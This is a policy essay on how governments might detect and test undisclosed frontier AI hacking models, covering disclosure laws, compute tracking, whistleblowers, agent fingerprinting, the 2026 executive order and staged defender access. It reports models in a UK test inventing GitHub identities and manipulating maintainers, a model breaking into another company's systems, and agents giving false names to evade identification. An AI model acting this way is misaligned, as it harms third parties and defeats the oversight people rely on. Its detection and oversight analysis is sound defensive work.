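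California already does roughly this. A California Legislature analysis shows that late changes to SB 53 removed internal risk assessments from the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential and exempt from public records requests. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they must publish, but they must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

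Trade secrecy is a weak reason to withhold the most useful facts. A company can say that its internal model is much better at building exploits than any public model without explaining how it trained the model. Anthropic said this publicly about Mythos Preview and has kept its lead over most competitors since.

The risk of espionage is more serious. A collection of reports on the strongest unreleased models, the people who can use them and the weaknesses in their safeguards would be a valuable target for foreign intelligence services. Each additional office that holds a copy gives spies another place to steal it from. A state emergency office is unlikely to be better defended than the AI companies, which may be unable to keep out the most capable foreign governments.

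Delaney and colleagues recommend putting information about insider threats in a separate confidential annex, since it could guide a malicious employee. They add that companies should consider whether a misbehaving AI system could access their reports. Governments could go further and leave the most sensitive material at the company, where inspectors would read it without taking copies, an arrangement similar to one METR has used. Companies would still have to send governments a short notice that a dangerous model exists, but spies probably already assume that the leading companies have such models.

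Confidentiality also means that fewer people can notice when a report is wrong. Kwon and Casper point out that California and New York receive summaries rather than the underlying test results, and cannot independently check them. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, since others can hold them to their published safety frameworks, but that is less reassuring when the report itself is secret. A report can also mislead without being false, as METR showed when it criticized Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

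Employees can sometimes report what companies don't disclose. SB 53 protects those who report serious dangers, but only if their job involves managing those risks, and the legislature removed the protections for contractors. An engineer without such duties who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

Outside checks are a better answer, and the states are moving toward them. In 2026, Illinois passed a law similar to California's and New York's but with mandatory independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) also treats California's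 law, SB 53, as a first step, but calls for the state to get better at assessing models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of that paper's writers has since joined the state office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

California may soon go further. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face break-in. On December 7, lawmakers introduced several new bills. *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a plan to station independent auditors at the companies building the most advanced models. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses AB 1 as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been. It also endorses SB 27, a much more aggressive bill that could slow AI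 development directly. None of these bills is law yet.

Auditors could check what a registered company reports, but they would not find a model held by a foreign company that does no business in these places, or one that an intelligence agency had built for itself. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activities, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for national security.

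## How could a government detect a model it has not been told about?

A government can probably find the computing power behind a very large training run, but it is unlikely to notice somebody adapting an existing model. Finding the chips would not reveal how well the model can hack in either case, so a government usually needs to hear from someone who has seen the model at work.

### A large run and a small one

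Suppose a developer trains a new frontier model with 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold in California's law. It has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The run takes

5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 145 days. A second developer downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on hacking tasks, with a thousandth of the computation and 1,000 of the same chips. This takes 1.25 × 10^6 seconds, or about two weeks.

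*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, draw about 130 megawatts (MW). That is roughly what 100,000 American homes use. The first developer needs that much power for almost five months. The second needs about 1.3 MW for two weeks, an ordinary load for a large commercial building.

### Chip sales

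The first developer has to get its 100,000 chips through a supply chain that depends on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the memory those chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. The United States and the countries where these firms are based are therefore best placed to use sales and export records. China can do the same for chips made at home.

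Such records can already account for most chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. That is ten times as many as the first developer needs and a thousand times as many as the second. The records can also mislead because they name the buyer, who may have resold the chips or rented them out.

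### Satellite images and electricity

Large data centers are hard to hide from above. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, then check local permits. On December 3, 2026, the group estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true figure could be from 30% to 79%. An intelligence agency with better satellites should be able to find more. Any country can buy commercial images without the target's permission. Images can also expose false or outdated claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that company announcements didn't always match what the images showed at sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis.

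The method is much less reliable below about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data center above that size in its test and missed all four below it. That is a tiny sample, but the result is plausible because the cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could go undetected if its owner were actively hiding it. Analysts also make mistakes. Epoch AI once misidentified the cooling equipment at a Microsoft site and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

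A government can also search its own electricity grid. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) calculates that even 16 H100s with their cooling would use about as much power as 20 households. On their own meter, they would stand out because they run day and night. The Canadian utility BC Hydro has already found loads that Parshall estimates were about this size. It compared readings from its power lines with those from its customers' meters to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

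Chips that share a meter with a factory are harder to find, and inspectors would have to visit in person. Parshall estimates that 329 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding a single hidden site with 2,048 chips within two years, which implies about 700 possible sites. Inspectors would visit about 13 of them during the second developer's two-week run, so they would have roughly a 2% chance of finding the chips before it ended. They might find the chips later, but by then the developer would have the model. Parshall also assumes that the government can trust the meters, which rules out using the method on a rival's territory. Spreading a run over many small sites makes detection even harder, although Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, thinks that chip registries, whistleblowers and inspections could together make up for this.

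A meter on a data center's power supply can reveal AI training as well as the center's size. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, usually about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026) used this rhythm to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Over a full day, they still detected at least 87% of runs that used the best disguise they could devise, which required roughly two to four times as much computing power. These results come from simulations, not a real data center, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector. The country that hosts the data center would have to allow the meter.

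### Cloud records

The second developer might rent its chips from a cloud company, whose records would show who paid, how many chips they used and for how long. Governments with legal power over the company can ask for those records. The United States has an advantage because Amazon, Microsoft and Google are American.

But the records might not look suspicious. Running a thousand chips for two weeks takes about 350,000 chip-hours, which would cost less than $900,000 at an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour. A bill that size is not unusual for a large cloud company. The named customer could be a front for someone else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a developer could also divide a run among several providers to stay below reporting thresholds, much as money launderers split up their deposits. A state that uses its own data centers leaves no such records.

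### Why finding the chips is not enough

A perfect map of the world's AI chips wouldn't show which models are good at hacking. The same chips can train a video generator or a programming assistant, and their power use doesn't reveal which. There may also be no separate hacking project to look for, as with Mythos Preview.

More computation tends to produce a more capable model, so a very large training run is a good reason to start asking questions. But capability also depends on the training data, the methods and the software around the model, which outsiders can't see. Outsiders often can't tell whose model is on the chips either. Epoch AI notes that AI companies rent computing power from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and often keep secret who uses which site. Looking for large training runs also wouldn't reveal someone who has stolen a finished model, because they don't need to train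 it.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can tell a government that a model exists, what it did in tests, and who can use it. But the employee may have seen only one impressive test or have a grudge against the company, so officials would want documents or a second witness.

US law gives only patchy protection to insiders who report a hidden model. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of lawbreaking. Keeping a powerful model secret is often legal, so those laws may not protect someone who reports it. Contracts can also keep people quiet. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

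California's SB 53 protects only some AI workers. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) attributes this to late amendments. New York's attorney general has invited AI workers to report dangerous practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wish (*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*, 2026). Anonymity is useful, but a worker may soon be identified if only a dozen people knew about the model.

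The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill that senators from both parties introduced in May of that year, would go further. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, it would protect workers who take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back, plus double the lost pay. The bill had not left committee by June 2026, and the National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for it in October.

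Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) criticizes US law for making protection depend on whom the worker tells. This is a problem for unreleased models because much of what the public knows about them comes from people who spoke to reporters. Legisletter doesn't list reporters among the bill's protected channels. These laws would also offer little protection to an engineer in a Chinese company or a foreign intelligence agency.

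### Intelligence collection

Intelligence services can try to recruit that engineer, or intercept messages and steal test results. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources as highly feasible and usable within a year. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that suppliers' records could help, since a data center needs many specialized parts besides chips. Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that American and Chinese companies rent space in the same data centers, where a spy could plant a device near a rival's machines. They are concerned about Chinese spying on American firms, but presumably American spies could do the same to Chinese firms.

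Countries with large intelligence services can look for undisclosed models themselves, while smaller countries mostly depend on what their allies share. Intelligence sources may exaggerate, and a rival may feed them false information. Even when a report is right, an intelligence agency may be slow to warn hospitals or banks for fear of exposing its source.

### Traces in attacks

An attacked country can look for signs of an undisclosed model in what the attacker left behind. Great speed suggests automation, but ordinary scripts are fast too. A very large attack could come from a cheap model run many times. A burst of zero-days in unrelated products would be a better clue, though skilled people and known restricted models also find zero-days. A careful spy agency could have its model build the exploit in private and let people carry out the break-in, in which case the victim might see no sign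 of AI.

When an AI agent carries out the attack, defenders can sometimes identify the model. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that hold back fake passwords until the agent states which model it is and, in some cases, writes a few work notes. They then compared the agent's writing with samples from 15 known models. They identified the right model in 90% to 92% of attacks on two of these decoys.

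Most of that success came from agents identifying themselves truthfully. In a smaller test with six models, the researchers told the agents to give a false name. The agents did so 92% of the time, and accuracy fell from 95% to 8%. Accuracy recovered to 79% when the researchers ignored any name for which they had no writing samples. But among all 15 models, writing style alone identified the model correctly only 36% to 54% of the time.

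Identifying a model by its writing style is hardest when the model is undisclosed, because defenders have no samples of its writing. At best they would learn that it matched no model on file, and they might mistake it for a similar one. A model can also imitate another's style. *AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found that models posing as GPT-4o fooled methods based on style. The paper's own method, which looks at how an agent recovers from errors, was right 96% of the time. However, it requires the tester to give the agent its instructions, which the victim of an attack can't normally do.

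The attacker's own records are much better evidence. Pasquini and colleagues describe a case in which the security team Unit 42 identified DeepSeek as the model because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and settings. Unit 42 didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation, but it did need the attacker to make that mistake. And since anyone can download DeepSeek's models, knowing which model was used doesn't reveal who the attacker was.

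If a company hosts the model, its records can also help. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes using canaries, distinctive pieces of text that a defender plants for the agent to read. The company can search its records for the text and find the customer responsible. This might have saved time in July, when Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it. The method wouldn't work against a state that runs its own copy of a model.

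### Is there evidence of secret state hacking models?

No public evidence shows that any state has secretly trained its own frontier model for hacking. There is evidence that states use companies' models, such as the reports about the NSA and Mythos, and that militaries are interested in AI computing. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) examined the military links of Chinese data centers, a kind of intelligence that Strider sells. According to The Washington Times (2025), it found that an underwater center off Hainan was supporting AI assistants based on DeepSeek. DeepSeek is a public model, so this is not evidence of a secret one.

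In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster of the Atlantic Council raises the most specific suspicion of an undisclosed program. He speculates that a Chinese military complex could hide a data center for developing AGI, meaning AI that is as capable as people across most tasks. His own review, which he calls preliminary and non-specialist, found no public evidence of large computing facilities there. He correctly adds that China would try to conceal such a program, but public evidence would also be missing if no program existed.

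How much an unsuccessful search should reassure anyone depends on how good the search was. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a state has a secret site. If the search would find such a site only 30% of the time, then finding nothing lowers the chance to about 7%:

(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 0.07

If the search would find it 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 0.6%. Public searches of China are probably closer to the weak case. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 large data centers and 60 AI computing centers there in 2023, and a secret project could occupy part of any of them. A state that adapted an open-weight model on 1,000 chips would be even harder to find, and even a very good search for large data centers would provide almost no evidence of whether a state had done so.

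## What can government testing before release achieve?

Testing a model before release lets a government estimate the model's hacking ability and start warning defenders a few weeks early. US policy allows this testing only when the company agrees, and usually only when the company is about to release the model. A model that a company keeps for its own staff may never be tested, and hard-to-detect foreign models will not be tested either.

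### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump signed a weaker order than the one his staff had drafted. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30. Trump had planned to sign the earlier version on May 21 but changed his mind, reportedly after calls from his former AI czar, David Sacks, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS.

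The official text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its testing provisions work like this:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks, had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities.
2. The NSA's director decides what counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others.
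3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government can then choose those partners together.

Under the order, the fourth step is a review in the 30 days before the first partners get the model. News reports often describe it as a review in the 30 days before public release, which can be much later. For Mythos Preview, which partners received on April 7, a full 30-day review would have started on March 8, only 12 days after internal use began.

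The order sets no penalties, and "up to" 30 days means a company can offer three. It also states that these provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. However, it leaves agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls, unchanged.

Breaking Defense (2026) reports that companies can't opt out of the NSA's assessments. It quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, who objects that the NSA applies the label using a benchmark companies can't see or contest. His objection is fair for models already on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer. But the NSA would still need the developer's help to run the benchmark on an unreleased model.

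### What is known of the August framework

The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework for this. They finished it by the deadline at the start of August, according to a White House official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On August 4, more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to review it. The Chinese business outlet Yicai listed these companies in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026).

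Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but they may not have handed over any models since. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, would not say which companies were involved.

According to The Next Web, the benchmark and the threshold are classified, but the framework is not. The White House has still chosen not to publish the framework. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

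Most of what outsiders know about the contents of the White House's AI framework comes from unnamed people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers a model only if it is closed, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. Officials asked for model versions as close to release as possible, and a mix of officials will review them instead of a single office. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that outsiders don't know whether allied governments can be trusted partners.

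Axios' sources also said that models under review would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and that "employees" would have limited access to them. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's staff. If that is right, the framework restricts internal use, but only for the last month before release, by which time staff may already have been using the model for six months.

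The exclusion of open-weight models is the strangest part, because testing before release matters more for them. A company can switch off a closed model that proves dangerous, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. On the day companies learned of the exclusion, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said he wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI (Nextgov/FCW, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026). The exclusion spares American open-weight developers a delay, but Nolan found that some worry customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

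There are decent reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service would learn which abilities worry the NSA most. These reasons don't apply to the basic rules, such as who takes part and what happens when a model passes the threshold. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar argument to Nolan's readers in a post, saying that a rulebook doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it.

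### Has the government secretly rejected models?

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, Axios, December 6, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. The article compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and says the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". It cites no named or anonymous source for that claim, and does not name the models or explain what rejecting one involves.

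Some of the cases VandeHei describes may already be public. In mid-June, the Commerce Department used an export control directive to make Anthropic take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, as 高 recounts. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials had to approve each partner. The restrictions on Anthropic's models had cut off even parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, and the administration later lifted them.

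Two days after the article appeared, the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". The agency also said, according to The Straits Times, that its help lets companies develop their technology "at full speed with confidence". The agency mainly seemed to be responding to the reports about cryptography research, and its statement doesn't settle whether the administration rejected any models. Another agency could have made those decisions, or the NSA might not count a delayed release as slowing down technology.

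The secret rejections are an unsourced press claim, but the June restrictions show that the government can hold back a model even though the order bars licensing. In 高's article, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the result a "soft compliance" system. Ji thinks a company has little room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it was using and why it had restricted Anthropic's models.

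VandeHei calls the hidden reviews smart and proactive, and they may well have prevented some harm. But rejecting a release does not necessarily stop the company's staff from using the model, and if the review stays secret, hospitals and banks won't know to prepare for something similar.

### The civilian testers

The United States already had a body for testing models before the June order. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has voluntary agreements with several developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024 and later renegotiated them. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, some of them on models that were never released.

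In April 2026, CAISI and the NSA had access to Mythos Preview but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Yet the order gives CISA a leading role in designing the benchmark and doesn't mention CAISI. The Commerce Department is only consulted on the design, and the NSA's director isn't required to consult it about the threshold.

The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' consent, because Britain set it up as a research body rather than a regulator. It does sometimes get early access. Its first published tests of Mythos Preview used an older version than the one partners received in April, which suggests it had the model before the announcement.

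| | CAISI (US) | AI Security Institute (UK) | NSA (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Developers' consent | Voluntary, under the June order |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None under the order |
| What the public sees | Some reports, including detailed ones on Chinese open-weight models | Detailed results for named American and Chinese models | No test results |

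The two civilian bodies differ most in what they publish. The U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026), from the office of Senator Ted Budd, concerns reports in June that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. CAISI still published results for the Chinese model Kimi K3 with the UK institute in July, but the UK institute has also published how well Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra attack networks. Those British reports are more useful to allied governments and companies outside the trusted circle than dozens of unpublished American evaluations.

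Government testing can also cause harm. In July 2026, the UK institute gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off important safeguards for its tests. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They invented identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to manipulate people who maintain real software. The institute said the actions came from a few connected behaviors rather than separate incidents. It is now building real-time monitoring.

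Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems after Irregular, a private testing firm, set up an evaluation incorrectly. Every extra tester therefore adds another place where a model might escape or be stolen. A government test site could also be breached. Nextgov reported in November that hackers had breached an unclassified intelligence system used by the CIA, though a classified test site should be much harder to get into.

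### What a 30-day review misses

The order ties testing to release, but a model can do damage as soon as staff start using it. Neither the research model behind most of the Hugging Face damage nor Anthropic's Model 2 had a planned release date to count back from. OpenAI or Anthropic could have volunteered such a model for testing anyway, but the order doesn't require it.

Even when a company does plan a release, the review may start too late to help defenders much. Take the earlier example of a model that staff start using on February 1, 2027, and that the company releases on August 1. Suppose that the public and the partners get it on the same day. The government's 30 days then begin on July 2, five months into internal use. In that example, defenders need nine months for repairs and attackers have the same abilities by month eight. If officials warn defenders on the first day, the exposure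 is

5 + 9 − 8 = 6 months,

compared with seven months if nobody warns them before release. If officials spend all 30 days testing before they warn anyone, the review saves no time at all. A 30-day test at the very start of internal use would cut the exposure to two months (1 + 9 − 8).

Whether 30 days is long enough depends on what the testers want to learn. A computer can run hundreds of exploit-building tasks at once, so a month is plenty to see whether a model passes a fixed threshold. It is much harder to find out what a determined group could do with the model after building better tools around it. METR's team needed 11 weeks to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, a different but similarly open-ended question.

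A short test is better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If a model fails a task 20 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, and an attacker can try far more than 20 times.

Testing an early version of a model gives defenders more warning, but that version may be weaker than the finished model, as the UK institute's first results for Mythos Preview showed. Testing a nearly finished version gives a more accurate result, but by then the company has a launch date and customers waiting. The framework reportedly favors testing the nearly finished version. Testing twice would make more sense, once when the company's staff start using the model widely and again before release.

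Foreign models are the largest gap in pre-release testing. A Chinese company has no reason to give the NSA an unreleased model, and an intelligence agency with its own secret model certainly won't share it. American testers can download Chinese open-weight models once they are released, as CAISI has done, but by then everyone else can too. Testers may still learn something about foreign models from American ones, which show what abilities rivals might have soon or might already have.

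### Should an agency that hacks also be the tester?

The NSA breaks into foreign computers and helps protect the US government's most sensitive systems. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* quotes the agency's deputy director, Kosiba, as saying at an event in August, "We want access to all the models." He added that the agency would make the most of that access, but did not say whether any developer had already given it an unreleased model. "Access" might mean a private copy or just an account on the developer's own service.

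An obvious risk is that the NSA will treat a review as a chance to get new tools early. Defense One cites a *New York Times* report, based on accounts from current and former officials, that the agency was already trying out Mythos on US military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Under a related directive from June, intelligence agencies must give their staff the most advanced models without delay. An agency with those orders could gain from a month of exclusive access to a model, and from keeping secret what the model found.

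Nobody outside the agency checks its decisions, either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it. A badly set threshold could go unnoticed, whether it is so high that a dangerous model gets no special attention or so low that defenders may have to wait for tools they could have used safely.

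VandeHei exaggerates in giving the usual reply that the NSA is the only federal agency with the technical skill and staff to test the best models. CAISI has completed dozens of evaluations, and the UK's civilian institute has produced some of the best public evidence on Mythos and its rivals. But few organizations know as much as the NSA about attacking well-defended networks, and it can compare a model with secret methods that civilian testers may never have seen. Its advantage is probably greatest in code-breaking and in tests on classified systems.

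Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in the House, wants a civilian agency in charge, so that people can see and question its decisions. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a smaller change, in which federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the evaluation standards and cleared agencies would keep the final decision. These centers don't take money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. However, the Pentagon would appoint them, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so they would be less independent of the NSA, which they would be checking, than of the AI companies.

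Britain's intelligence services, by contrast, got access to Mythos Preview through the civilian institute. The United States could do something similar by letting CAISI receive the models, run the tests and report to Congress, with NSA specialists helping on the classified parts. The NSA could still use what it learned, but at least one other agency would know what it had learned and when.

### Voluntary tests or binding powers?

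The best argument for voluntary testing is that it already exists. Officials didn't have to wait for Congress, and developers have shared dozens of models. Companies may also be more open with testers who can't punish them, especially about early models that still have problems. A rule written this year could be out of date next year if models gain abilities that nobody thought to test.

Since August, the administration has asked for more promises but hasn't created a legal duty. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In October, a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents and began work with a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts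 work with a 120-day clock*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force.

A company can break its promises when keeping them would put it at a disadvantage. A developer that is losing a race has the strongest reason to skip a month of testing, and being behind does not make its model safer. Senator Warner, who argued for mandatory testing in June, has since published a bill with a section on testing frontier models before public release (U.S. Senate, 2026).

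In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would go further. It would require frontier developers to undergo risk assessments and outside testing, and to have evaluators stationed inside their companies. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would address the main gap in the June order, because evaluators could see models that staff already use, and the waiting period would apply even if the company never released the model. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

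高 reports that OpenAI favors a single national law that would replace state rules, while Anthropic wants to keep the state laws unless Congress passes a law at least as strong. Google has suggested having an independent body check voluntary audits, with industry backing and federal supervision.

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules in their own favor, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. A large company can easily pay for audits and a testing team, while a start-up might not be able to. Anthropic would also gain if its rivals had to slow down. But the waiting period would slow Anthropic's research too, and a law could exempt small companies by applying only to the most capable models.

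The charge applies at least as well to the existing voluntary arrangement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft of the framework, but many smaller developers still don't know what it says. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, told Nolan that the White House was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. He thinks it will be more arbitrary and burdensome than what the Biden administration did. Sacks and Thierer would presumably prefer less government involvement of either kind, but they don't explain how defenders would then learn about a dangerous model in time.

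A more serious objection to binding powers is that the government might misuse them. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax limits on some military uses of its models. An administration with the power to block training could threaten to use that power in a similar dispute and call the threat a safety measure. The danger is greatest if the tests are secret and companies cannot appeal.

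Requiring companies to submit models for testing is easier to defend than giving the government power to block them. The requirement could apply to any company whose model is clearly better than public models at building exploits, starting when the company's staff begin to use it widely. Officials would be warned months earlier without having to decide whether the company may go ahead. If Congress also adds a power to block models, it should at least require published criteria and review by a judge who can see the classified evidence.

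## Who should be given access first?

The people who maintain widely used software should get a strong hacking model first, because their fixes protect everyone who installs them. National cyber defense agencies should get it at the same time, since they have to help everyone else prepare. In 2026, many big software makers got early access, but the US and EU cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ENISA, were not among the first recipients.

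Staged access means giving a model to selected defenders before its wider release, so that they can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. This works only if the developer is ahead of the attackers. If criminals can already download an equal model, holding one back handicaps the defenders who are left out. The recipients must also be trustworthy and have enough staff to make the repairs, and their accounts must be secure against outsiders.

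These conditions pull against each other. More recipients can repair more software, but they also have more passwords to lose. Suppose each organization has a 0.1% chance per month of letting an outsider use its login. With 50 organizations, the chance of at least one leak in a month is

1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 5%.

If each organization with access had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% with 200 organizations and about 86% with 2,000. The 0.1% is only illustrative, and a developer can close a leaked account, which it can't do with stolen weights. But outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

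### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with roughly 50 partners. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June 2, or about 200 per partner. Anthropic said the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching the flaws.

In the same announcement, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including companies in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many of them maintain software that other organizations rely on. Anthropic looked for partners whose code could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked, and it estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to choose the first 200 recipients. A water utility serving 40,000 people would not qualify by that measure,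 but it would benefit if the maker of its control software did.

New partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement doesn't list. Techzine reports that partners may use the model only for defense. This rule is hard to enforce from the outside, because a request to find flaws in a program looks much the same whether the user wants to repair it or attack it. The NSA has reportedly used Mythos in planning offensive operations, so either the agency has different terms or the rule is less strict than reported.

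Partners pay $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. At those prices, a search that reads 200 million tokens and writes 20 million would cost $7,500. Many small organizations could afford that once or twice, but they would have more trouble paying somebody to check the results and install the fixes.

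Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The roughly 200 participants in Glasswing after the June expansion were at most about 0.1% of that number.

### How OpenAI vets its users

OpenAI chose to admit many more people and check who they are. On April 14, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it would expand its Trusted Access for Cyber program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that no one should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that objective criteria such as identity checks should determine who gets access.

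In practice, the two companies' approaches were more similar than this suggests. OpenAI still chose who got its new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, first. It started with a limited group of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers, and promised to expand the group later.

In August OpenAI split its program, by then called Daybreak, into two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the usual outer filters. Daybreak Red adds models trained for hacking. OpenAI measured how often each setup carried out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or getting around a login:

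| Setup | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
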